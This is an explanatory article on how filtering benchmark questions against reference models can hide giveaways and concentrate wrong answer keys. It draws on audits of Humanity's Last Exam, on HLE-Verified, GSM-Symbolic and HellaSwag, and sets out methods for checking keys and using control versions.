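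Held-out models can also reveal that a filter has failed. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. A model should need to read the question to answer it, so Ovcharov hid the question and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders. Ovcharov dropped any question for which Haiku chose the right option at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing.

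GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same options, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, GPT-5.4 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%. Another 14 held-out models scored about what their preference for particular answer letters would predict. If Ovcharov had tested only those 14, the filter would have seemed to work. Held-out models should therefore include some that are stronger than the reference model.

The filter found real giveaways, since 11 of the first 12 held-out models scored between 52% and 79% on the questions it removed. But it couldn't find giveaways that Haiku was unable to use. Ovcharov checked whether the stronger models had memorised the examination and found no evidence that this explained their scores. The models may instead have recognised which option sounded like real law. That takes legal knowledge, which the examination is meant to test, but not the ability to apply the law to a question.

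Models whose guesses resembled Haiku's also seemed to lose more from the filter. Across the 12 models, the correlation between agreement with Haiku and the size of the loss was 0.89. Much of that comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which answered "A" to 92% of the questions. Without it, the correlation is 0.58, which could be chance with only 11 models.

Comparing reference models with held-out models is informative only if the two groups are otherwise similar. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful requests only if models from at least two of five families refused them. This could favour those families, so the paper compared 15 models from them with three from other families. The 15 were safer on average, which the paper attributes to the strength of the Claude and GPT models among them. That explanation may be right, but a comparison with only three models, not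 matched for overall safety, can't settle the question. Li's approach of matching each filter model with others of similar overall accuracy is more convincing.

### Keeping some unfiltered questions

Matching models this way requires scores on questions that no model has selected. Li could check MMLU-Pro because the original MMLU questions were still available. Makers of a new benchmark can set aside a random sample of the original pool before they filter or rewrite any questions, then publish scores on that sample alongside the harder set. With a sample of 500 questions, the margin of error on a score of 90% is under three points.

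The following invented results show how the sample helps. Model A was the only reference model, B comes from the same developer, and C comes from a different one.

| Model | Unfiltered sample | Harder set | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| B (held out, same developer) | 90% | 52% | 38 points |
| C (held out, different developer) | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

All three models do equally well on the original questions, so the harder set alone would wrongly make C look much better than the others. A's score fell 20 points more than C's, probably because the makers selected questions that A got wrong. B took no part in the revision, but its score fell eight points more than C's, which suggests that it shares some of A's weaknesses.

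The sample also keeps questions about abilities that A had already mastered, which may be missing from the harder set. The makers still have to explain why C lost 30 points. More demanding questions could be the cause, but a wrong answer key would also lower C's score, no matter which company developed C.

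## Checking the answer keys of questions that models fail

Filtering for questions that a model fails also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, just as a revision loop keeps broken rewrites. Even a low error rate in the original pool can therefore become a high error rate in the harder benchmark.

### How wrong keys build up

Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and the reference model solves 90% of the 970 sound ones. It fails 97 sound questions and all 30 with wrong keys. If the makers keep only the 127 questions it fails, the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to 24%.

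More generally, let e be the share of candidates with a wrong key and a the share of sound questions that the model solves. If the model never gives the answer in a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among its failures is

e ÷ [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

The table gives this share for three error rates.

| Sound questions solved (a) | e = 1% | e = 3% | e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
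| 90% | 9% | 24% | 53% |
| 98% | 34% | 61% | 85% |

If several models all have to fail a question, a is the share of sound questions that at least one of them solves. This is usually higher than any single model's share, so requiring more models to fail a question raises the share of wrong keys among the questions they all fail.

A model's answer sometimes matches a wrong key. If this happens with probability m, e(1 − m) replaces e in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. For a model that matches a quarter of the wrong keys, as it would by guessing among four options, the 24% in the table drops to 19% and the 61% to 54%. Filtering lowers the error rate only if the model matches wrong keys more often than it solves sound questions (m > a). That could happen if the question writers and the model share a common misconception, or if the model has seen the answer key.

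The denominator is the share of all candidate questions that the model fails. Benchmark makers know this share, so they can divide a plausible answer-key error rate by it to estimate how many of the failed questions, as a proportion, have wrong keys.

### How Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions on more than a hundred subjects, with 41% in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the process.

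Contributors first had to show that current models failed their question. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. A short-answer question passed only if every model that tried it got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

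The models therefore failed about 19% of the attempts. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and no model matched any of those keys, 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%, would have had a wrong key before anyone reviewed them. This estimate is rough because a contributor could make several attempts with versions of the same question.

Contributors had reason to keep trying, since the organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. A contributor with a correct answer key might have to rewrite a question several times before every model failed it, but a question with a wrong key would usually pass at the first try. A contributor who hadn't noticed the error could easily take the models' failure as proof that the question was hard.

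Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the 13,000 questions. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it clearer. In the second round, organisers and reviewers selected the final set from about 6,000 candidates. The organisers did not expect reviewers to check the full reasoning behind each answer, because many questions were very specialised.

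The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. The makers later offered rewards for error reports and removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web.

### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, published an audit called *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. FutureHouse's tools and a team of human experts compared the answers and reasoning given for HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. They found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points that doesn't account for mistakes by the auditors.

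One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that chemists predict it would be a solid, and that it may be too reactive to count as noble. Papers from 2002 also leave it out of their lists of noble gases on Earth. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, would be marked wrong.

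Another question asks how long a pharmacist can use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key is one hour, based on a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse read the standard as applying that limit to vials but not to ampoules, which the pharmacist should use immediately. An independent expert agreed. A set of slides on a California government website may have caused the confusion. AI search tools that find these slides tend to reach the same wrong answer, so a model can match the wrong key by making the same mistake as the question's author.

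FutureHouse's auditors thought that the rule that questions had to defeat models had encouraged trick questions that confused even their own writers and reviewers. They also noted that reviewers could skip checking the reasoning if it would take more than five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reported that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

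A question about snakeflies shows a weakness in the audit. The solver must choose what adult snakeflies have been seen eating, and the key is nectar. FutureHouse found no paper that reported this for snakeflies, only for related insects. But failing to find a supporting paper is weaker evidence against the key than finding one that contradicts it. Most of the other options involve plants or insects native to New Zealand, where snakeflies don't live, so a solver could still reach nectar by elimination.

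### The makers' reply

HLE's makers revised their paper after the audit and published their own figures. They had already asked students from leading American universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The makers used the first sample to find common faults, such as answers that depended on rounding, and fixed or removed similar questions across the set. After the second sample, they estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public questions, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

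A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, put the share of disputed questions at about 18%. The share rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. The choice of rule therefore explains about seven of the eleven points between the makers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

| Review | Questions covered | Result |
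|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | 29% contradicted by published research |
| HLE's makers | All public questions | 15.4% disputed |
| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% disputed |
| HLE's makers, counting any single dissent | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% disputed |

None of these figures is exactly the share of wrong keys, since experts can disagree because a question is ambiguous, and they can all agree on a wrong answer.

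The makers give good reasons for using several experts. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. The makers add that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, so an auditor who looks for independent proof of the answer sets too high a standard. The snakefly question may be an example.

Their defence of questions based on contributors' own experiments is less convincing. They wanted to test knowledge that isn't on the web, and they accept that outside reviewers often can't confirm the answers. But if a model's answer differs from a key that reviewers can't confirm, nobody can tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

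### Repairing HLE

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went further and tried to check and repair all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models. Their first stage decided which questions were sound as they stood:

1. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the reasoning separately.
2. Several AI models each tried the question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key.
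3. Alibaba's own experts looked at both sets of results. They accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that the statement and the answer were right.

In the second stage, two independent teams of experts each proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable. Models generated further repairs, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals. They were supposed to change as little as possible and preserve what each question was meant to test. In the end, they accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and labelled 689 uncertain, with a note on the kind of specialist who might settle each one.

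Some of the original answer keys were clearly wrong. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and asked where the damage was. The original key was the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. The corrected key is the midbrain, where the nerve starts.

Other corrections are more debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both draft and target. The original answer was slightly below 1, because the two roles use different routines on the graphics chip that round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which the formula gives when both models assign every word the same probability. An engineer could defend the original answer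 as a description of real hardware, but the new one is the textbook answer, which a model is also more likely to give.

### Why 668 accepted questions don't mean 1,832 wrong ones

HLE-Verified accepted only 27% of the questions unchanged, but far fewer than 73% were wrong. Many revisions changed only the reasoning accompanying the answers, which is not normally used in scoring, and others corrected formatting. In computer science, notation and formatting accounted for 94.6% of the faults in question statements.

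The 689 uncertain questions are a mixture too. Repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually agree on an answer. Questions from other subjects, such as engineering and the humanities, went to the uncertain group if the first stage hadn't accepted them. When the reviewers didn't accept an answer in those other subjects or in physics, they labelled it uncertain between two thirds and three quarters of the time, and rarely wrong.

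The published scores allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision, and reported separate scores for the questions whose statement or key had changed. If a share s of the questions changed and the rest stayed the same, the gain on the whole set should equal s times the gain on the changed questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points on the whole set and 29.94 on the changed questions, so s is about 26%. The other models' scores give values between 24% and 29%, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a change that could affect scoring.

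Some of those changes would have been harmless formatting fixes, so the share of seriously faulty questions among them is lower than a quarter. But if the new keys are right, it can't be much below a tenth, because DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 11 points overall, and a model can gain 11 points only if its mark changes on at least 11% of the questions. This estimate leaves out the uncertain questions, which probably contain more errors.

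In biology and medicine, the reviewers judged 38% of the answers they hadn't accepted in the first stage to be wrong. Assuming they accepted questions in this subject at the same rate as in HLE as a whole, they judged 28% of all the subject's answers to be wrong. This is close to FutureHouse's 29%, though the two audits covered slightly different subjects.

### What the corrections did to scores and rankings

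The table gives the average accuracy over five runs. The changed questions are those with a new statement or key.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
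| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 on the changed questions, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained slightly more than 10 overall. The models kept the same order on the full set, except that a tie at 30.0% became a gap of 0.6 points. The model that scored best on HLE was therefore the same with the faulty keys.

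The gaps between models did change. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, and Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 5.1 to 2.4. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, but it leads by only 2.3 points. With about 560 questions, each score has a margin of error of around four points, so the new order may be partly due to chance.

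The original scores on the changed questions also test the assumption that models never match a wrong key. Before the corrections, models scored 8% to 20% on these questions. Some of those marks were legitimate, since a question with a badly formatted statement may still have had the right key. The others must have come from matching a wrong key, so m in the formula was above zero but probably small.

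After the corrections, the models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. Models taking HLE state how confident they are in each answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and how often they are right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Much of the apparent overconfidence came from models being sure of right answers that the key had marked wrong.

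### Did the audit favour questions that models can solve?

In the first stage of HLE-Verified, strong models' failure on a question could lead experts to re-examine it. In the second, models read other models' earlier answers and proposed new keys. An audit like this could easily find more errors in questions that models can solve, because a correct answer that conflicts with the key draws attention to the error, and a question that no model can solve gets no correct answer. Experts might also accept an answer too readily when several models agree on it.

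The scores fit this worry, since the corrected questions are much easier than the others for the weaker models. Subtracting the changed quarter from the totals shows that Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 24% on the unchanged questions, compared with 43% on the changed ones after correction. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 31% and 47%. Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly the same on both, at 48% and 49%.

There is also a harmless explanation. HLE accepted sound questions only if the models of 2024 failed them, but a question with a wrong key got through however easy it was, because correct answers were marked wrong. Some of the corrected questions may therefore be easy, and weaker models should do much better on them than on sound questions selected for difficulty, even if the auditors found every error. The uncertain questions, which may still have wrong keys, also lower the scores on the unchanged set.

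Both explanations could be true, and the published scores can't distinguish between them. A better test would be to have one group of experts check a random sample of questions without help from models, have another group check the same sample with model answers, and compare the errors they find. If the extra errors that the second group finds are mostly in questions that models solve, the model answers are biasing the audit.

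The other worry is that Alibaba's experts could have favoured answers from Qwen models, since Alibaba develops them and they are tested on the exam. In that case, Qwen3-Max-Thinking should have gained more than the other models on the changed questions. It gained 34.3 points, and the other six gained 34.4 on average. Claude Opus 4.5 is an especially useful comparison because its original scores match Qwen3-Max-Thinking's to the last published digit on both sets, and the two gained almost the same amount. However, such an exact match means that one row could contain a copying error.

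This comparison is reassuring about the keys, but it can't detect whether the answers of several leading models influenced the corrections, because those models would all have gained. Zhai and colleagues published the corrected questions with notes on each change, so other researchers can check them.

### Current scores on both versions

By September 2026, Google was also using HLE-Verified. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* gives 54.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the revised set, while Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives 45.4% on the original. The 9.5-point difference is in line with the older models' gains, although Google may not have used exactly the same questions or settings as Zhai and colleagues.

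The same guide lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at 45.7% on the original set, so the newer model appears not to have improved there. It did improve on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, from 81.6% to 90.8%. A score for Gemini 3.7 Flash on HLE-Verified would show whether faulty keys hid an improvement on academic questions too.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored higher on the original questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising Anthropic's results, gives its scores as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code. Without tools, the model failed 43.2% of the questions. If the makers' disagreement rate of 15.4% were the true share of wrong keys and the model matched none of them, those keys would account for 36% of its failures. The same calculation gives 17% for o1, which scored 8.0% in early 2025, so the same wrong keys would distort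 the comparison more as models improve.

Models with search tools can also look up the answers. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of HLE and papers that discuss its questions. To counter this, Anthropic blocked known sources, had another Claude model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Claude Mythos Preview had found it in such a source. A wrong key can help detect copying, because a model that gives the same wrong number has probably seen the key if no sensible calculation would produce that number.

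HLE's makers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach the highest score that the faulty questions allow. Some developers may already have stopped relying on the exam. Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 4 includes neither version.

### How to audit the keys

An audit that looks only at failures can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model solves 450 of the 900 with correct keys. Of the other 100, it answers 50 correctly, matches the wrong key on 20, and gives some other wrong answer on 30. Its original score is 47%, because the 20 matches count as correct and the 50 correct answers don't. Correcting the keys of the questions it failed raises the score to 52%. Correcting the keys of the 20 it matched as well lowers the score to 50%.

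Auditors should therefore check questions that models passed as well as those they failed:

1. Before filtering, draw one random sample from the questions that the reference models failed and another from those they passed.
2. Give each question to at least two experts in the subject, without the key, the author's reasoning or any model's answer. Let them use reference works and take as long as they need.
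3. Compare their answers with the key. If they differ, ask the author to reply to the experts' reasoning, then have another expert decide.
4. Label the question sound, wrong or uncertain, and record the reason.

The experts need to work without seeing the author's answer or explanation, because it is easier to accept a plausible explanation than to come up with one. An expert who reads that the pharmacy standard allows one hour may check only that the standard contains a one-hour limit. An expert who has to find the answer alone is more likely to notice that the limit is for vials. Letting the author reply helps keep unusual but correct answers from being rejected, like the ones that HLE's reviewers confirmed with an old paper.

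The error rate in each sample then has to be weighted by the size of the group it came from. Suppose the models failed 400 candidate questions and passed 600, and experts checked 100 of each. If they found 20 wrong keys among the failures and 3 among the passes, the estimate is 80 wrong keys in the first group and 18 in the second, or 9.8% of all candidates. With samples of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 13%. If the makers keep only the 400 questions that models failed, they should expect a fifth of the answer keys in their benchmark to be wrong, and they need to check all of them.

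When reviewers can't check every question at once, they can start with those where several strong models agree on an answer other than the key, or where other statistical signs suggest a fault. Low model confidence may also help them find unclear question statements. In HLE-Verified, models' average confidence on questions with faulty statements rose by 2 to 11 points after the repairs. Reviewers should use these signs only to decide which questions to check first, and should still estimate the error rate from the random samples.

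A correction should restore the question that the author meant to ask, without adding help. In the question about the blood pressure drug, the drug group's pressure fell by 12 mmHg and the placebo group's by 9. If the makers had wrongly stored 12 as the answer, they would only need to change the key to 3. Adding "remember to subtract the effect of the placebo" to the question would give away the step that it tests. If the passage had left out the placebo result, the makers would have to add it, because no solver could find the answer without it.

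Some corrected questions will turn out to be easy. Dropping these and keeping only the ones that models still fail would filter the set again and concentrate any errors the audit missed. The benchmark's makers can instead move easy questions to a separate set, or keep them if the specification calls for some. They should also publish scores on the old and corrected versions from the same runs, with the uncertain questions listed separately, so that readers don't mistake the effect of better keys for a later model's improvement.

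## Comparing with control versions and with people

A question with a correct answer key can still be hard for reasons unrelated to the skill it is meant to test. To check for this, benchmark makers can compare versions of a question that differ in only one respect, so that a change in scores has one likely cause. They can also give the questions to people who have the skill and see whether those people also find the revised versions harder than the originals.

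### Changing one thing in a word problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made controlled changes to the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. They turned 100 problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. A program then filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 test sets of 100 problems each.

In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The solver has to find the price of a 60-minute call, which is $31. The team tried these changes on such problems:

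- **New names.** Different people, places, foods or currencies appear in the same problem.
- **New numbers.** The prices and times change, but the steps stay the same.
- **Added clauses.** With one more clause, the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the answer becomes $24. With a second, bills over $10 get a 25% discount, and the answer becomes $18.
- **An irrelevant clause.** Someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190.

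When only the names changed, models' average scores stayed close to the originals. Changing the numbers lowered the averages more and made scores vary more from set to set. The table gives results for six of the 25 models. The first column of scores is for the original 100 problems.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
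| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem leaves the reasoning unchanged, so a lower score suggests that the original score was too high, perhaps because the model had seen the problems in training. Adding clauses requires more reasoning, so it should make a good test of reasoning harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores fell faster with the second added clause than with the first, and take this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But small errors also compound over more steps, and the team acknowledges that a clause doesn't always add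 exactly one step.

The irrelevant clause lowered accuracy the most. Both o1-mini and the small model Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing Llama 3 eight worked solutions to the same problem without the irrelevant clause hardly helped.

Some of these clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The answer key gives $60, which doesn't account for the donation. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming the writer mentioned the donation for a reason. But in another problem, o1-preview mistakenly took 10% off today's prices because they had been 10% lower last year.

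The score of o1-preview, the newest model in the study, barely fell when the problems had one or two more clauses. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is more useful as an example of how to run such an experiment than as a measure of what models can do now.

### How much of the fall is chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a t-test to check whether changing the names and numbers in questions lowered scores by more than chance would. The test compared the average score on the 50 new sets with the original score, which it treated as exact. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. Its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the uncertainty in their average is only 3.4 ÷ √50, or about half a point. The fall of 5.9 points looks very large by comparison.

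However, the original score comes from only one set of 100 problems, so it may be a few points too high or too low. The fall is only about 1.7 times the standard deviation of 3.4 points, so it could be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues needed a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh's team disagrees about the right assumptions but accepts that the falls are not statistically significant under Ivanova's.

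The pattern across models is harder to dismiss, because 22 of the 25 scored higher on the original problems than on the new versions. Training on the originals could explain this. The new versions also have slightly more three-digit answers, but two of the models added numbers of that size almost perfectly when tested separately. Some of the results also need checking, because Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores on the problems with new names and numbers, though they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The objection matters much less for the versions with added or irrelevant clauses, where many scores fell by more than 20 points.

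### Counting the answers that change

Neither of those tests uses the fact that each new question has a partner. A paired analysis does. It counts the questions that a model gets right in the original version and wrong in the revised one, and those that go the other way. Here are invented results for one model on 300 questions:

| | Revised version right | Revised version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
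| Original right | 249 | 21 | 270 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 255 | 45 | 300 |

The score fell from 90% to 85%. Of the 300 questions, 273 had the same result in both versions, 21 went from right to wrong, and 6 went from wrong to right. If the revision made no difference, each of the 27 changed results would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the typical gap between the two counts would be √27, or about 5. The actual gap is 15, nearly three times as large, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would have given a margin of error of 5.3 points, too large to rule out chance as the cause of a five-point fall.

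The same fall would be weaker evidence of a real change if 40 answers had become wrong and 25 had become right. The gap would still be 15, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8. A score can also stay about the same when many answers change. GPT-5-mini's score barely moved in EpiQAL's controlled rewriting test, which could mean that few of its answers changed or that about as many became right as became wrong.

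Some of a model's answers change between runs of the same questions, so the makers should also run the original version twice. If about 12 answers change between the two runs of the original and 27 change after the revision, the revision probably affected some questions. The makers can then read the 21 questions that the model newly failed. They should also read the six it newly solved, since a rewrite may have added a hint.

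### Hiding the question

For a multiple-choice test, the most drastic control version removes the question and leaves only the options. A model that still does well must be using something in the options.

SWAG, a 2018 test of everyday reasoning, needed a control version. Each question described a scene from a video and offered four possible next events, three of them written by a language model. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG and still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone, because it had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text.

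They built HellaSwag to remove these clues. A better language model, GPT, wrote many wrong endings, and BERT tried to tell them from the real one. A program replaced the endings that BERT easily recognised as wrong, then repeated the process until BERT did badly. The scenes came from how-to articles and from ActivityNet, a collection of video captions.

At this stage, BERT scored 25.5% on the video questions, which is what guessing would give. But people scored only 60%, because many of the "wrong" endings were plausible. Workers then rated the endings, and the team replaced the wrong endings that seemed realistic and kept the scenes on which workers agreed most. People's score rose to 94%, while BERT's roughly doubled to 51.7%. Much of the original difficulty had therefore come from bad questions. On the entire finished benchmark, BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%.

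Six years later, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models with the scene hidden. It used all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set and counted as each model's answer the ending to which the model assigned the highest probability per token. The table shows four of the ten models. The two middle columns of scores add up to each model's total paired changes.

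| Model | Scene and endings | Right only with the scene | Right only without it | Endings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46% | 14% | 5% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 19% | 4% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 24% | 2% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 23% | 1% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the endings still reveal a lot about the correct answer. The filter removed the clues that BERT could use in 2019, but not the ones that later models can use, as happened with the Ukrainian judges' examination.

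Chizhov and colleagues looked for the clues by having Gemini 2.5 Flash label every question, and checked a sample of its labels against those of two people. In 85.1% of the questions, Gemini found implausible wrong endings, such as one that recommends seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". It found language errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of the questions and in the right endings of 24.1%. Length is also a clue, since Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't. Other faults make questions harder, such as having more than one good ending, which was true of 8.0% of the questions.

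The study's main figure is that about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same without the scene. Chizhov and colleagues go too far in inferring from this that the scene plays no decisive role in most questions. An unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the scene, and the model may still have used it. For example, a model might understand every scene and score 100%, but also be able to pick 65% of the right endings by their style. Removing the scenes would leave 65% of its answers unchanged, even though it had used the scene every time.

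Their conclusion is still reasonable that HellaSwag is a weak measure of everyday reasoning but can help to rank models when combined with other tests. Memorised answers seem unlikely to explain the results, because models often kept the same wrong answer when the scene was removed. All ten models chose the right ending without the scene on 18% of the questions, which would almost never happen if they were guessing independently.

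Chizhov and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on benchmarks with and without the questions. In WinoGrande, the options are single words, such as two names, and offer no clue to the answer. The model scored 58.9% with the question and 49.8% without it, about the 50% expected from guessing. On PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do something, it scored 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without it.

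Carefully chosen distractors can give away answers too. The question about the blood pressure drug offers 3, 9, 12 and 21. Someone who sees only these numbers may notice that 12 − 9 = 3 and 12 + 9 = 21, and guess that 9 and 12 come from the passage, which leaves 3 and 21 as the likely answers. Benchmark makers who add distractors should therefore test the old and new versions with only the options shown. If the score rises, the new distractors have made guessing easier.

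### Machine-written and human-written versions

In many revision loops a language model writes the new questions, so it matters whether they are as demanding as questions written by people. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared model-written and human-written questions for two reading tests. DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage, and CondaQA tests reasoning about what a negative statement implies. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new versions of both from Wikipedia passages in the original datasets. The team revised its prompts over several rounds until most of the questions followed the guidelines for the originals.

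Sixteen language researchers then judged samples of both kinds without knowing which was which. They rated the machine-written questions valid more often than the human-written ones. The figures were 81.2% and 78.1% for DROP, and 64.5% and 58.1% for CondaQA.

They were also easier. The table gives the scores of five models on questions that passed the team's checks. DROP scores include partial credit for answers that share words with the answer key.

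| Model | DROP, human | DROP, machine | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3% | 81.8% | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 84.8% | 69.8% | 84.1% |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 90.9% | 72.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5% | 74.6% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.9% | 75.8% | 70.7% | 76.3% |

The five models kept the same order on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o moved from last to first. The team also counted how often a model answered a question correctly for a passage and all three edited versions of it. By that measure, Llama was first on the human-written benchmark and last on the machine-written one. Judging by the percentages, there were only 43 human-written groups and 44 machine-written ones, so each score has a margin of error of around 15 points, and such changes in order could easily be chance. The rise of 17 to 24 points on DROP is too large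 and consistent to be chance.

The difference in difficulty may not be due only to who wrote the questions. The people who wrote DROP had to find questions that an older model, BiDAF, couldn't answer, and GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. The team also discarded machine-written questions on which fewer than two of three people agreed, and some of those may have been difficult. The study is therefore good evidence that a valid question can be too easy, but weaker evidence that language models can't write hard ones.

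### Giving both versions to experts

Control versions can identify what lowers a model's scores, but not whether the new difficulty is fair. Suppose makers give the original and revised questions to models and to experts in the subject, and get one of these invented results:

| | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 90% → 60% (30 points) | 95% → 92% (3 points) |
| Second result | 90% → 60% (30 points) | 95% → 70% (25 points) |

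The experts' score fell by three points, so they can still answer nearly all the revised questions. Most of the questions must therefore be clear and have correct answer keys. The models' scores fell by 27 points more than the experts' did, and the benchmark's makers need to find out why.

A 25-point fall means that the revision made the questions harder for almost everyone. The revision may have worked, since questions with more reasoning steps should be harder for experts too, or it may have broken the questions. The experts' answers help show which. If they mostly agree on an answer other than the key, the key is probably wrong. If they split between two options, the question may be ambiguous. If they reach the key when they have more time, the question is probably sound and difficult.

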